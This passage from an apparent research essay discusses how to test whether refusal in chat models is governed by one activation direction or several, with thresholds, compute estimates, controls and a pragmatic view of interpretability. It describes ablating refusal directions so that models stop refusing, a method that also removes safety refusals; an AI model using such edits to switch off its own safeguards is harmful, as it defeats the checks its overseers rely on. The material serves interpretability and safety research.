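The first pattern would favor the strong reading of Arditi and colleagues' title, and the second would favor separate directions. The third would partly support both sides, and the results of Joad and colleagues suggest it is the most likely. The two sides could prevent later arguments by agreeing on thresholds beforehand. For example, they could accept a single control if directions from other kinds work at least 80 percent as well as a kind's own direction in five of the six models, and separate controls if they work at most 20 percent as well.

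As with the refusal cones, none of these patterns would show how many mechanisms there are. The team would also need to find which components write each direction on ordinary prompts. If ablating one set of components stopped only refusals of harmful requests, and ablating another set stopped only the other kinds of refusal, that would be good evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Cost, and whether a unique location matters

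The design has 72 combinations of model, contrast set and method, with 25 directions each, or 1,800 directions. Removing each direction on 400 refused prompts and adding it on 400 answered prompts requires generating 1.44 million replies. At an assumed 200 tokens per reply and 2,000 tokens per second, this would take one GPU about 40 hours. Training the 600 directions that use gradient descent would take another 300 hours, at an assumed half hour each. A team on a small budget could drop that method, since the choice of contrast set seems to matter more.

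The greater burden may be on people's time. Chat models refuse few harmless requests, so researchers have to sort through many candidates to find enough refusals, and someone has to check the judge's decisions. But many simpler tests take almost no extra work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that shuffled labels and random rotations need no retraining, and that researchers can estimate the variation between samples from activations they have already saved.

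Some researchers doubt that the search for one true location is worth this effort. On the pragmatic view, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a model, and several may be equally good. A developer who wants to reduce false refusals needs a direction that works on new prompts, even if other directions would work as well. Lee and colleagues similarly ask that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, so that developers can use them to find and fix faults.

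On this view, a replication doesn't need to find a unique answer, but it still needs controls and held-out prompts, because a direction that is useful on one dataset may be useless on the next. Some purposes also depend on location. A developer who freezes a "safety region" during further training needs to know that the model's safe behavior doesn't depend on weights outside it. Someone who deletes dangerous knowledge needs to know that no other copy remains. In these cases, the study has to test the rest of the network as well as the place it identified.
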